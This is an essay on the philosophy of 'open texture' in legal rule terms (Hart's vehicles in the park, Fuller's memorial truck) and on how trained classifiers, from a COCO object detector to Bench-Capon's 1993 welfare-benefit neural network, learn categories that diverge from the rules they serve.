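# Open-textured rule terms and the categories that trained classifiers learn

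## How rule terms and trained classifiers sort the world

A rule term is a general word that determines what a rule covers, such as "vehicle" in a traffic law, "nudity" in a social network's rules, or "school" in a military manual. People apply such words easily to most cases but hesitate over others. Philosophers of law have studied this hesitation since the mid-twentieth century, often under the name "open texture". A classifier is a computer program that assigns inputs to categories after training on examples that people have labelled. Organisations with more cases than their staff can review often use a classifier to identify the ones a rule covers, but the category it has learned may cover different things from the rule term.

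In an invented example, an online marketplace forbids sellers to list weapons. Too many listings arrive each day to read, so the company trains a program on photographs labelled "weapon" or "not a weapon" and blocks whatever the program classifies as a weapon. This blocks a hunting rifle but not a teapot. People also list a blunt cavalry sabre from 1850, a replica pistol, a fishing knife and a crossbow. Whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about sabres, but the program still classifies the sabre as quickly as the rifle and gives its answer in the same form.

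### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, a former member of the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea of open texture in "Verifiability", a symposium paper of 1945. He called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and William Kneale, another speaker at the symposium, supplied the English phrase (Thornton 2023, *Closing In on Open Texture*). Waismann was arguing against the doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it. Suppose someone says that there is a cat next door, and I check by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, it could be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. The way people have used "cat" so far doesn't settle which.

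Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, turn this into a definition. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. Waismann's other example was gold. Chemists can define it by its spectrum, but a substance might turn up that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. He thought that most empirical concepts were open in this way and that mathematical ones were not, because once the sides and angles of a triangle are given, no later discovery can raise doubt about whether it is a triangle.

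Gold is a disputed example of open texture. Many philosophers hold that words for natural kinds are exempt, because science will discover their boundaries. Shapiro and Roberts leave that question open, but suspect that many philosophers would accept Waismann's thesis for words such as "car", "chair" and "house". Most rule terms, such as "weapon", are like these words, because science will not discover their boundaries.

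H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, brought the phrase "open texture" into law. His chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" in *The Concept of Law* (1961) begins with two ways of teaching a standard. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son that this is how to behave. The second boy has to guess which details matter, such as whether to use the same hand, whether to do it slowly, and whether to put the hat under the seat. He relies on common sense and some knowledge of what adults care about.

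Hart claims that the spoken rule removes only part of the guesswork. In familiar cases people agree that the general word applies. Other cases share some features with the familiar ones but lack others, so one can argue either way, and no convention dictates the answer. At that point the wording does little more than the father's hat did. It gives the plain case as an example, and whoever applies the rule has to ask whether the new case resembles it "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Hart calls the cases where the word plainly applies the core, and those where its application is debatable the penumbra. He illustrated this with a rule against vehicles in a park. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Lon Fuller replied that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

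Hart gives two reasons why legislators cannot remove the doubt by writing a better rule. They cannot know every combination of circumstances that the future will bring. Their aim is therefore also unfinished, because they have not yet decided how much of one good to give up for another in cases they never pictured. Further rules about how to interpret the first rule reduce the doubt but do not remove it, since they also consist of general words.

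What Hart calls formalism avoids the choice by picking out certain features of the plain case, declaring them necessary and sufficient, and applying the word to whatever has them, whatever the consequences. This makes decisions predictable, though it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". In the extreme form, which Hart calls the jurists' "heaven of concepts", a word has a single meaning in every rule of the legal system. A company that trains one weapon detector and then uses it for its rules on sales, advertising and violent pictures has come fairly close to this extreme, probably without meaning to.

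Scholars dispute whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, thinks they did not. Waismann needed events beyond anything we can now imagine, whereas Hart's legislators were thinking about motor-cars and could easily have thought of roller skates. Bix also denies that Hart derived judges' discretion from the nature of language. Hart at times concedes that judges could read rules in a way that left them no discretion, but he objects that the results would be bad, which Bix considers an argument about policy.

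Hart answered in a July 1991 letter to Bix, which Thornton quotes, that his point was not only about statutes. He wrote that any language with general terms for classifying empirical things will have borderline cases "calling for fresh regulation". Thornton finds the letter inconsistent with Hart's earlier writings and concludes that "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* is another name for ordinary vagueness. In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) argues that any open texture in law beyond that of its language is a contingent feature of some rules in some legal systems. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness.

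Bix seems right about the examples, since people can be unsure how to classify a sabre without imagining anything as strange as a gigantic cat. But anyone who builds a classifier has to consider both Hart's and Waismann's ideas, because they concern doubtful cases that arise at different times. Hart's are already present when the program starts work, while Waismann's arise later, when something appears that the training examples could not have contained. Open texture can be defined to cover both, as the permanent possibility that a case will arise for which the existing use of a word gives no settled answer. If discretion in the penumbra is a matter of policy, as Bix's reading holds, then a company can let a program settle doubtful cases, though Hart thought the drawbacks of that option too great.

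### Vagueness, ambiguity and contested words

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers agree that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, in which competent speakers hesitate or disagree. A man of 180 cm is a borderline case of "tall", and an elevator is a borderline case of "vehicle". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1978 experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg as evidence that people disagree with one another about elevators and are inconsistent in their own answers. Other doubts can be settled by inquiry. If a photograph leaves it unclear whether a pistol is a replica, someone could pick up the pistol and find out. *Vagueness* reserves the phrase "absolute borderline case" for cases that no possible inquiry could settle.

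Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy with an agreement to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 m. The marketplace could likewise announce that any blade over 15 cm is a weapon, which would stop most of its arguments about knives. But when a seller first offered a computer file from which a buyer can print a gun, that rule would not settle whether the file is a weapon. Shapiro and Roberts take a clearer example, "mother," from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. The word was never vague in the way "tall" is. Then technology made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum and another to carry the child, and the old usage did not determine which was the real mother. People can decide the new case one way, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms, but each response leaves some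 open texture.

Ambiguity differs from vagueness. An ambiguous word, such as "bat", has several meanings, and the context usually shows which one the speaker intends. The distinction is less clear than it looks, since one can also describe "tall" as having many very close meanings, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm".

In contested cases, people disagree because they hold different views of what the word or the rule should mean. W. B. Gallie wrote in 1956 of "essentially contested concepts". Law has many candidates, such as "reasonable care" and "due process". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes such standards as calling on people to construct a view of what care or process requires, and reports Ronald Dworkin's claim that such abstract expressions are not vague at all. Plainer words can also be contested. One moderator at the marketplace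 believes that the weapons rule exists to prevent injuries, and allows the blunt sabre. Another removes it, believing that the company should not earn money from instruments of war. Both know exactly what the object is, so a sharper photograph would not settle their disagreement.

### How training produces a category

To train an image classifier, engineers first fix a label set, the list of categories from which the program must choose. They collect images and have people attach one of the labels to each. The program turns an image into numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic that pick out features, and ends with one raw score for each label. A formula converts the scores into probabilities. For raw scores z₁ to zₙ, the usual one is

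pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

A loss function then measures how far the probabilities are from the labels that people gave, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce that difference. Nobody writes a definition of "weapon" at any stage. Like Hart's second boy, the program learns from examples, but it has many more of them and lacks the boy's background knowledge of the setting they come from.

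The probabilities in that formula always add up to one, even for an object that fits none of the labels. The program usually reports the label with the highest probability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that vagueness returns here when two labels score nearly the same. It also notes that even the best label may have a very low probability, and it identifies this case with Waismann's open texture. A low score is a useful but unreliable warning, because training fits the scores to the labels on the supplied examples and does not guarantee a low score for an object unlike any of them. A crossbow may score 0.98 as a weapon even though people disagree about whether crossbows count as weapons. A rifle in a badly lit image may score only 0.5, though anyone who saw the rifle itself would call it a weapon without hesitation.

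With only two labels, one number is enough. Write s(x) for the score of input x, and t for the threshold, the score at or above which the company treats the output as "yes". The learned category is then the set

L = { x : s(x) ≥ t }.

Every input is either in L or outside it. A rule term divides the same inputs into three groups, so each input falls into one of six combinations.

| | s(x) ≥ t: blocked | s(x) < t: allowed |
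|---|---|---|
| Clear positive (hunting rifle) | correct | missed weapon |
| Clear negative (teapot) | false alarm | correct |
| Penumbra (blunt sabre) | an answer, with no agreed standard to check it | an answer, with no agreed standard to check it |

The threshold usually comes from a calculation about costs. Let M be the cost of missing a weapon and F the cost of blocking a lawful listing, and suppose that s is an accurate probability that the listing shows a weapon. Allowing the listing costs s·M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − s)·F. Blocking is the cheaper course when s·M ≥ (1 − s)·F, which gives

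t = F / (F + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a missed weapon is nine times as bad, t falls to 0.1. This reasoning is sound for rifles and teapots, where everyone can say what a mistake would be. But lowering t from 0.5 to 0.1 also makes the site treat every sabre and fishing knife that scored between those numbers as a weapon, even though nobody has amended the rule or considered whether it should cover sabres.

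### A thousand listings

Suppose 950 of 1,000 listings are clear, meaning that any competent person who knew the rule would give the same answer, and the other 50 fall in the penumbra. The company tests its program on the clear listings, and the program classifies 941 correctly and 9 incorrectly, an accuracy of 99%.

Two programs, A and B, could give identical answers on the 950 clear cases, with 99% accuracy, while A blocks all of the other 50 and B blocks none. Any other program that matched them on the clear cases would have the same accuracy there, however it answered the other 50. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to answer those, more than a thousand trillion. The test result gives no reason to prefer any of these programs without an assumption about how answers in the core carry over to the penumbra, and people dispute such assumptions in the penumbra.

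To test the programs on the 50 as well, the company needs the right answers for them. If a policy committee with authority over the rule decides that 30 of the 50 are weapons and 20 are not, A has 971 right out of 1,000 and B has 961. If the committee decides that none are weapons, A has 941 right and B has 991. The programs' outputs are the same either way. Until the committee decides, "accuracy" on the 50 has no settled meaning. The company can still report a figure by taking the majority answer of three labellers, but that figure measures agreement with two or three labellers.

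Some philosophers would object that every word has a sharp boundary and we just don't know where it lies, which is the epistemic view of vagueness. Dworkin held that questions of legal right virtually always have a right answer. If either view is correct, A and B already have a true accuracy on the 50, but the company would still have no agreed list of answers to compute it from. Hart held instead that the law leaves a choice, which a judge makes. His view fits better with what a tester can observe, though that doesn't prove it.

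In *Garner v Burr*, an English case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it along behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed them, reasoning that Parliament had wanted, among other things, to protect road surfaces, and that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of that Act. If a classifier had labelled the coop "not a vehicle", its label would have matched the magistrates' decision but been wrong under the appeal court's. The ruling applied only to that Act, so it did not settle whether the coop would count as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from a park.

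People do tend to agree on which words are open-textured. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), researchers asked 26 participants to mark such words in a legal text. Pairs of participants agreed at an average of 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four annotators flagged much the same clauses as a group of 24, so a company could use a small group to find the parts of its rules that need a human ruling. However, people who agree that "weapon" is open-textured may still disagree about whether a sabre counts as one.

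### Five sources of mismatch

A learned category and a rule term can differ over cases that any person would find easy, as well as over cases in the penumbra. There are five common reasons.

1. The label set lacks the rule term. A program trained to tell rifles, swords and kitchen knives apart has no category "weapon", so somebody has to decide which of its labels add up to one.
2. The labellers answered another question. If the company asked them "Is there a blade in this picture?", their answers record blades, and a bread knife counts as much as a dagger.
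3. The model learned a proxy, a feature that goes along with the intended category in the training data but does not define it. If dealers photograph guns on green felt, a billiard table may score high.
4. The deciding fact is not in the input. A photograph does not show whether a pistol can fire; nor need it show whether a building is a civilian object, which in the law of war means any object that is not a military objective.
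5. The world or the use of the word has changed since people labelled the examples. Sellers begin to offer drones that drop grenades, or the public comes to call something a weapon that it used to call a toy, and the program goes on applying the category it acquired from the old pictures.

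## The rule against vehicles in the park

Hart first used the park rule in a lecture at Harvard in 1957, which he published the next year as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A legal rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. Hart thought that this plainly ruled out an automobile. He was less sure about bicycles, roller skates and toy automobiles, and he asked about airplanes too. Schauer thinks that Hart almost certainly took the idea from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about whether an airplane was a vehicle under a statute against moving stolen vehicles across state lines. (The Supreme Court held that it was not.)

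Hart was arguing against the legal realists, mostly American writers who stressed how little the rules of law settle. He believed they had spent too long on difficult appeals and had forgotten the many cases that never reach a court because the answer is obvious. As a legal positivist, he also thought people could identify the law without first working out what was morally right. The park rule suited his argument because a keeper can turn away a car without making a moral judgment. A judge deciding whether the rule bans roller skates must consider what it ought to cover, but Hart saw no reason why that should put the ban on cars in doubt.

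### Fuller's truck

Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard, replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck, "in perfect working order", on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other citizens find it ugly and invoke the rule against vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck fell within Hart's core or penumbra.

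If the word "vehicle" has a core, a working truck ought to be in it. Yet it seems odd to use a traffic rule to stop people from mounting a truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Fuller argued that people apply a rule by asking what the whole provision is for, not by matching one of its words to an object. A car driving through the park could hit somebody, unlike a truck on a pedestal. On this view, even the ordinary car is an easy case because of the rule's purpose, which is so obvious that nobody notices having thought about it. Hart could have accepted that purpose matters for roller skates, but not, at least in 1958, that it always decides the case of the car.

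Fuller gave another example, a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off while sitting upright. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The rule was presumably made to stop people from using the station as a lodging house, which only the second man has done, even though only the passenger has slept.

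Schauer prefers Fuller's station example to his park example because sleep is a physiological state, so nobody can deny that the passenger was asleep. Some people would deny that the memorial is a vehicle, on the grounds that a thing that cannot move is no longer one. A tank with its moving parts welded together may not be a vehicle, while a truck that lacks only its keys probably is. If the memorial is not a vehicle, the words of the rule already permit it, and Fuller has no conflict between the rule's words and its purpose. Schauer thinks Fuller would narrowly win this argument, since people talk about "disabled vehicles".

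The 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* is such an example. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, who had named him in his will. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

Schauer also thinks that Fuller misunderstood why his own example worked. Fuller wrote as though a word had no meaning apart from the context of its use. But if the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have cited the rule against vehicles, because poppies are not vehicles on any reading. The truck is a puzzle only because readers already understand "vehicle" to include trucks. The wording of the rule covers the truck, but that result seems wrong. Schauer distinguishes such cases from the ones that interested Waismann, in which the meaning of a word does not settle whether it applies.

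### Covering too much and too little

In a 1991 book, Schauer named the two ways a rule's wording can depart from its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, explain them with the example of John, who forbids shoes in his apartment to keep the floor clean. His rule is over-inclusive because it stops a friend from trying on a brand-new pair that would not dirty the floor, and under-inclusive because it lets in a friend who has walked barefoot through mud.

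If W is the set of acts that the words cover and P is the set that the purpose gives a reason to forbid, then

over-inclusion = W \ P, the acts in W but not in P,

under-inclusion = P \ W, the acts in P but not in W.

Suppose the park rule's purpose is to keep visitors safe. The memorial truck is then in W but not in P, and a galloping horse is in P but not in W. Nearly every rule that names a type of act will have cases of both kinds, because the act is only roughly correlated with the harm. Shoes are a proxy for dirt in the same sense that green felt could be a proxy for guns, so lawmakers face the problem of imperfect proxies before anyone trains a program. A classifier that reproduced W exactly would also reproduce its mismatch with P.

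Schauer argues that whether the park keeper should ignore W and apply P depends on how far one trusts the keeper. A legal system may accept some bad results to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules whenever they think they can improve on them. In *United States v. Locke*, the Supreme Court enforced the words of a statute that required people to file a document "prior to December 31", despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include December 31 itself.

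Following a rule's words can produce fewer mistakes than judging by its purpose, even if the words sometimes give a bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applying the words gives a bad result in 5 cases out of 100. A keeper who thinks about purpose corrects 4 of those 5 but misjudges 6% of the other 95, perhaps by letting in a friend's van that looked harmless. The keeper now makes about 6.7 mistakes instead of 5. His discretion would reduce mistakes only if he misjudged fewer than about 4.2% of the ordinary cases. Nobody knows these rates for a real park, and a better keeper would change the answer. Struchiner and colleagues mention that following the text is also quicker, and that it lets people who disagree about morals know what the rule requires and plan accordingly. Schauer describes a family driving a pickup truck to a picnic who see the sign and turn around.

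Hart later softened his position. In *The Concept of Law* he wrote that legal rules were always open to exceptions that nobody could list in advance, which Schauer considers a habit of common-law lawyers and not a necessary feature of rules. In a 1983 preface, Hart conceded that a legal system could use purpose or intention, as well as language, to separate the core from the penumbra. Such a system might well let the truck in. Hart and Fuller would still have disagreed about whether every legal system has to work that way. Schauer adds that they also seem to have disagreed about what lawyers and judges actually do, which is an empirical question.

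### Experiments on text and purpose

Struchiner and colleagues ran four studies with volunteers recruited through social media. In the first, 272 people considered a restaurant that bans dogs to keep them from disturbing customers. Each person judged four of eight incidents. Among those who read about a quiet dog that looked like a toy in its owner's bag, 90% thought it broke the rule. Only 27% thought a robot dog broke it, although participants rated the robot as much more of a nuisance (4.6 versus 2.6 on a seven-point scale). Opinion was split on a guide dog, which 48% thought broke the rule.

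The second study asked 200 people about four rules, including Hart's. When an act went against both the text and the purpose of a rule, 93% found a violation, and when it went against neither, 4% did. The figure was 62% for acts that went against only the text (over-inclusion) and 22% for acts that went against only the purpose (under-inclusion). Participants with legal training gave similar answers. If Fuller's claim is about how people ordinarily understand rules, the 62% is hard to reconcile with it. But the researchers did not make the breaches of text and purpose equally serious, so the gap between 62% and 22% does not measure how much more the text matters.

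The park was the one scenario that did not fit the pattern. The researchers had chosen a toy car as something the rule's words covered but its purpose did not. Participants mostly denied that the text applied, with an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. Hart had thought toy cars were a debatable case, and these readers apparently felt less doubt than he did.

In the first two studies, the same people answered questions about the rule, its text and its purpose. For the third, the researchers wrote 24 borderline cases and asked each of 175 volunteers only one kind of question. In one case, the law forbids sending text messages while driving, and Felipe dictates a message to his phone at the wheel and causes a serious crash. Some participants judged whether he had broken the law, others whether he had sent a text message while driving, and others whether he deserved moral blame. Across the 24 cases,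 average judgments that someone had broken the rule correlated with judgments about the text (0.55) and with judgments of blame (0.61).

This could have happened because the cases were unclear, as Hart would have expected, or because people were answering more spontaneously. The fourth study, with 364 participants, returned to clear cases and varied the accompanying questions. Without a question about blame, participants gave over-inclusion and under-inclusion cases similar ratings as violations, 3.46 and 3.54 out of 7. When participants also had to judge whether the person was blameworthy, over-inclusion cases scored 4.58 and under-inclusion cases 3.45. People were more willing to apply the rule's wording when they could separately record that the person had done nothing wrong.

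The questionnaire may thus partly explain the preference for text in the first two studies. Struchiner and colleagues distinguish a spontaneous way of judging, which gives more weight to moral purpose, from an analytic way, which keeps closer to the text. The evidence for the shift is weaker among people with legal training, for whom the key interaction was no longer statistically significant. The results also do not show whether purpose is part of what people mean by a rule, or whether people understand rules as text and are reluctant to accuse the blameless. Brian Slocum and Kevin Tobia have since proposed, in "Pragmatic Textualism" (2025), that reasoning about consequences is an aspect of linguistic meaning, according to a CV from Florida State University (2026). If so, text and purpose are harder to separate than was assumed in these experiments.

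### Which things people call vehicles

Tobia's earlier study, *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), examined the word "vehicle" apart from the park rule. American judges often use a dictionary to find a term's ordinary meaning, and some now search a corpus, a large collection of texts, to see how people use the term. Tobia tested whether either method recovers what people understand by "vehicle".

Tobia divided participants into three groups. The first just answered questions such as "Is a canoe a vehicle?" The second received a dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something". The third received data from a news corpus, including a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric", "motor" and "driver", and some sample sentences. For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that they had to rely on the material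 they were given. He first ran the experiment with 206 people and ten objects, then repeated it with 25 objects and a larger sample of 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public.

Legal training made little difference. Judges, students and the public gave strikingly similar answers, and each group was divided internally over the same things. A canoe split all three roughly in half. (About 5% of the public denied that a vehicle was a vehicle, which gives some idea of how carelessly people fill in surveys.)

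Judges classified vehicles less accurately when they used corpus data or a dictionary. Every judge who relied on ordinary understanding counted a bus as a vehicle, but only 68% of the judges with corpus data did. Most people regard an airplane as a vehicle, but about 81% of the judges with corpus data answered that it was not. The dictionary led some judges to include too much. About 32% of those who used it accepted a pair of crutches as a vehicle, compared with 8% of those who did not. Tobia estimated that anyone relying on one tool alone would be wrong in one of every three to five cases, depending on how many people must agree before something belongs to the ordinary meaning.

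A smaller experiment suggests why. Tobia asked people to rate ten objects on whether each was a "prototypical" vehicle and whether it was "technically" one, and analysed the answers of the 82 who passed a comprehension check. The corpus results correlated closely with the prototypical ratings (0.93), and the dictionary results with the technical ones (0.95). Writers mention cars far more often than horse-drawn carriages, so usage data mostly describe cars. Tobia warns against what he calls the Nonappearance Fallacy, the inference that an airplane is not a vehicle if nobody in a corpus calls it one. Lee and Mouritsen, who had championed the corpus method, replied in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that Tobia misstated their views, though they accepted that his criticisms showed a need to refine the method.

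Even with a perfect survey, the park keeper would still have to choose between the broad and narrow senses of "vehicle". Tobia suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" might reasonably cover bicycles, while one on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" seems aimed at things like cars. Lawyers also disagree about bicycles. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that the law professor William Eskridge rejected Justice Antonin Scalia's view of bicycles and held that people commonly consider them vehicles.

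### A camera at the gate

Suppose a council now fixes a camera to the park gate and connects it to an object detector, a classifier that draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each box. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs released by Microsoft and university researchers in 2014. COCO's 80 labels are arranged in groups, and the "vehicle" group has eight: bicycle, car, motorcycle, airplane, bus, train, truck and boat. An alarm sounds when the detector finds any of these.

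COCO's label groups were not designed for park rules, but they determine the answer to some questions that divided Tobia's judges. A canoe would most naturally be labeled a boat, and so count as a vehicle. The judges also disagreed about skateboards. COCO has a skateboard label but puts it in the sports group, so a skateboard does not set off an alarm.

Schlag (1999) recalls in *No Vehicles in the Park* that later writers added examples to Hart's list, including an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair. Here is what the detector could do with five of them.

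| Arriving at the gate | Exact COCO label | What the detector could return | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | bicycle | "bicycle" | yes |
| Pram with a baby | none | "person", or a wrong label for the pram | only by mistake |
| Electric wheelchair with its user | none | "person", perhaps "chair" | only by mistake |
| Ambulance on call | none | "truck", "bus" or "car" | yes |
| Truck for the memorial | truck | "truck" | yes |

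The bicycle is one of Hart's doubtful cases. He would say that the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether bicycles are banned, so somebody has to choose. For Fuller, the answer would depend on what the council was trying to prevent. Bicycles may enter if it wanted to keep out engine noise and fumes, but perhaps not if it was worried about collisions with small children. The council may never have considered the question.

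The pram has wheels and carries a passenger, so by Hart's method one could at least argue that it resembles a vehicle. Fuller would readily allow it, because people take babies to parks. The purpose of the rule decides this case too, but almost any purpose that a sensible person could attribute to the council would permit prams. The detector outputs no label for the pram, for the unrelated reason that COCO has no label for prams. Concluding from the missing label that prams are not vehicles would be a version of Tobia's Nonappearance Fallacy.

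An electric wheelchair is harder for Hart because it has a motor and carries a passenger. For Fuller it is again easy if the rule exists to protect visitors, because the user is a visitor. The decision depends on whether this person needs the chair to get around the park and whether some other law requires the council to admit it. A photograph may suggest that the person needs the chair, but it cannot show what the law requires. If the detector mistook the chair for a motorcycle, the council would stop a disabled visitor because of a label that nobody had chosen for wheelchairs.

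Every judge in Tobia's ordinary-understanding group called an ambulance a vehicle. Hart would therefore place it in the core, and would have to make an exception to let it in. Fuller would say that a rule meant to protect people in the park never applied to an ambulance coming to save one of them. Either way, the decision depends on whether there is an emergency. The dispatcher knows this, but the camera image offers only indirect evidence, such as flashing lights. The detector would return the same label whether or not there was an emergency.

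The timing of the decision matters for the truck. Once the truck is on its pedestal, a picture contains at least a hint that it is a memorial. On the day it arrives, however, it may be driven through the gate, and the detector correctly returns "truck". Hart in 1958 would have to agree that "vehicle" covers it, although after his 1983 concession he could allow a legal system to exempt it because of the rule's purpose. Fuller would let it through. A decision based on purpose requires knowing where the truck is going, whether it will stay there, and whether anyone with authority has approved the memorial. A poor detector that failed to recognise the old truck would give the result Fuller wanted, but the council would be wrong to take that as a sign of good judgment.

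A newer system that accepts any words as labels, or that answers questions about pictures, would handle prams and wheelchairs better. Someone would still need to supply the facts about the emergency and the council's permission.

### Silverman's program

In *Mind, Machine, and Metaphor* (1993), a book on artificial intelligence and legal reasoning, Alexander Silverman had tried a different way of programming the park rule, using written rules and no training examples. According to Osterman's (1994) review of the book, Silverman set out the program in a hypothetical language and included a version in PROLOG, a programming language for logical rules, in an appendix.

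In a program of this kind, the programmer writes statements of the form "if A and B are both true, then C is also true", and the computer applies them repeatedly to the facts it receives. A much simplified version of the ordinance would be "if X is a vehicle, and X is in the park, and X is not exempt, then X violates the ordinance". The programmer then has to define "vehicle", perhaps by wheels and an engine, and "exempt". Silverman found that the programmer had to define a considerable amount to get even the simplest results. Emergency vehicles needed their own ad hoc rule.

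The program could not handle Fuller's memorial, which is a tank in Silverman's version, because the facts the program relied on were the same for a statue and an ordinary vehicle. The programmer could add an exemption for monuments, but would then have to define a monument. Silverman pointed out that an object that stays in one place and never runs might be a monument or an abandoned car. The programmer could instead enter as a fact that this tank is a monument. The program would then give the right answer, but only because a person had already decided the case.

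Silverman also imagined a robot that puts barricades across the entrance, treats whatever gets past them as not being a vehicle, and leaves the police to catch the rest. Osterman calls this cheating, because Silverman had not allowed the written program to miss anything. The complaint is fair, though many parks do much the same with bollards. Bollards sort arrivals by width, so they let in bicycles, prams and wheelchairs but stop ambulances. For this reason, some councils install bollards that the fire brigade can unlock.

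Silverman concluded that rigid rules could not capture the law, and he put more hope in connectionist systems, or neural networks, which learn from pairs of inputs and correct answers. The detector at the gate is such a network, but like the PROLOG program, it cannot identify the truck as a memorial, because it was trained on photographs labeled with the names of objects. To handle Fuller's case, a network would at least need facts about the veterans' plans and the council's approval, along with examples of how someone had decided similar cases under the rule.

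## A neural network trained on a welfare rule (1993)

In the year Silverman's book appeared, Trevor Bench-Capon (1993), a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, tested the kind of program that Silverman was hopeful about. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, he asked whether a neural network could learn a legal category from decided cases alone. He also asked whether someone examining the trained network could find an acceptable rationale in it, meaning grounds that would justify its decisions, and whether they could extract written rules from it.

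Other programmers had handled open texture with methods that required a lot of work from experts or users. In 1986 Sergot and colleagues had turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. It worked out the consequences of the Act's definitions, but the user had to decide whether each undefined term applied. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, observe that such a program asks whether someone had a good reason for claiming late in the same way that it asks whether someone is over 65. Some programmers instead wrote rules both for and against applying a term. When these conflicted, the program showed the user both arguments or followed a general principle, such as preferring the more specific rule. Others stored past cases in programs such as HYPO, which dealt with trade secret disputes and compared a new case with old ones on points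 such as how many people already knew the secret.

A network seemed to avoid most of this labour. In principle, nobody had to analyse the law if there were enough decided cases to train it on.

### The invented benefit

Bench-Capon made up a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. With a real and poorly understood area of law, he would have had no way to check what the network had learned. To qualify, a person had to meet six conditions:

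1. The person is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The person has paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

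Conditions 1 and 6 are awkward because the effect of one fact depends on another. A person's sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65, and the same distance can qualify one visitor and disqualify another.

Each case had 64 inputs. Twelve were the facts used in the conditions: age, sex, the five contribution years, marriage, absence, capital, distance and type of patient. Bench-Capon filled the other 52 with random values that did not affect the result, to see whether irrelevant facts would interfere with learning.

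A computer program generated 2,400 training cases. In half of them, the person met all six conditions. The other 1,200 were split into six groups of 200, one for each condition. Everyone in a group failed that group's condition, and the program filled in the remaining facts at random, so most of these people failed several conditions.

Bench-Capon trained three networks, each with 64 input nodes and one output node, where 1 meant entitled and 0 meant not entitled. The first had a single hidden layer of 12 nodes, the second had hidden layers of 24 and 6, and the third had hidden layers of 24, 10 and 3. On 2,000 new cases from the same generator, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively. The 52 irrelevant inputs had reduced accuracy very little. Bench-Capon thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

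He then created test cases that met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The two smaller networks gave an output close to 1 at almost every age, so they would have accepted a ten-year-old who met the other conditions. The largest network did respond to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young, and the ages at which it began accepting men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied the distance, all three networks gave an output near 1 at every distance, for both in-patients and out-patients.

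### Why four conditions were enough

Bench-Capon's explanation is that someone who fails one condition usually fails another too. Suppose a network has learned only the spouse condition and ignores the other five. It correctly rejects the 200 people generated to fail that condition. If half of the other 1,000 ineligible people are also not the patient's spouse, it rejects those 500 too, for a total of 700 of the 1,200 ineligible people.

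The same reasoning covers any number of conditions. A network that knows k of the six wrongly accepts

1,200 × (6 − k)/6 × (1/2)ᵏ

ineligible people, and it makes no mistakes about the 1,200 who qualify.

| Conditions known | Ineligible people rejected | Wrongly accepted | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 25 | 99.0% |

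Four conditions therefore give almost exactly the networks' accuracy. Failing some other condition served as a proxy for being too young, much as snow in the background of a photograph can be a proxy for a wolf.

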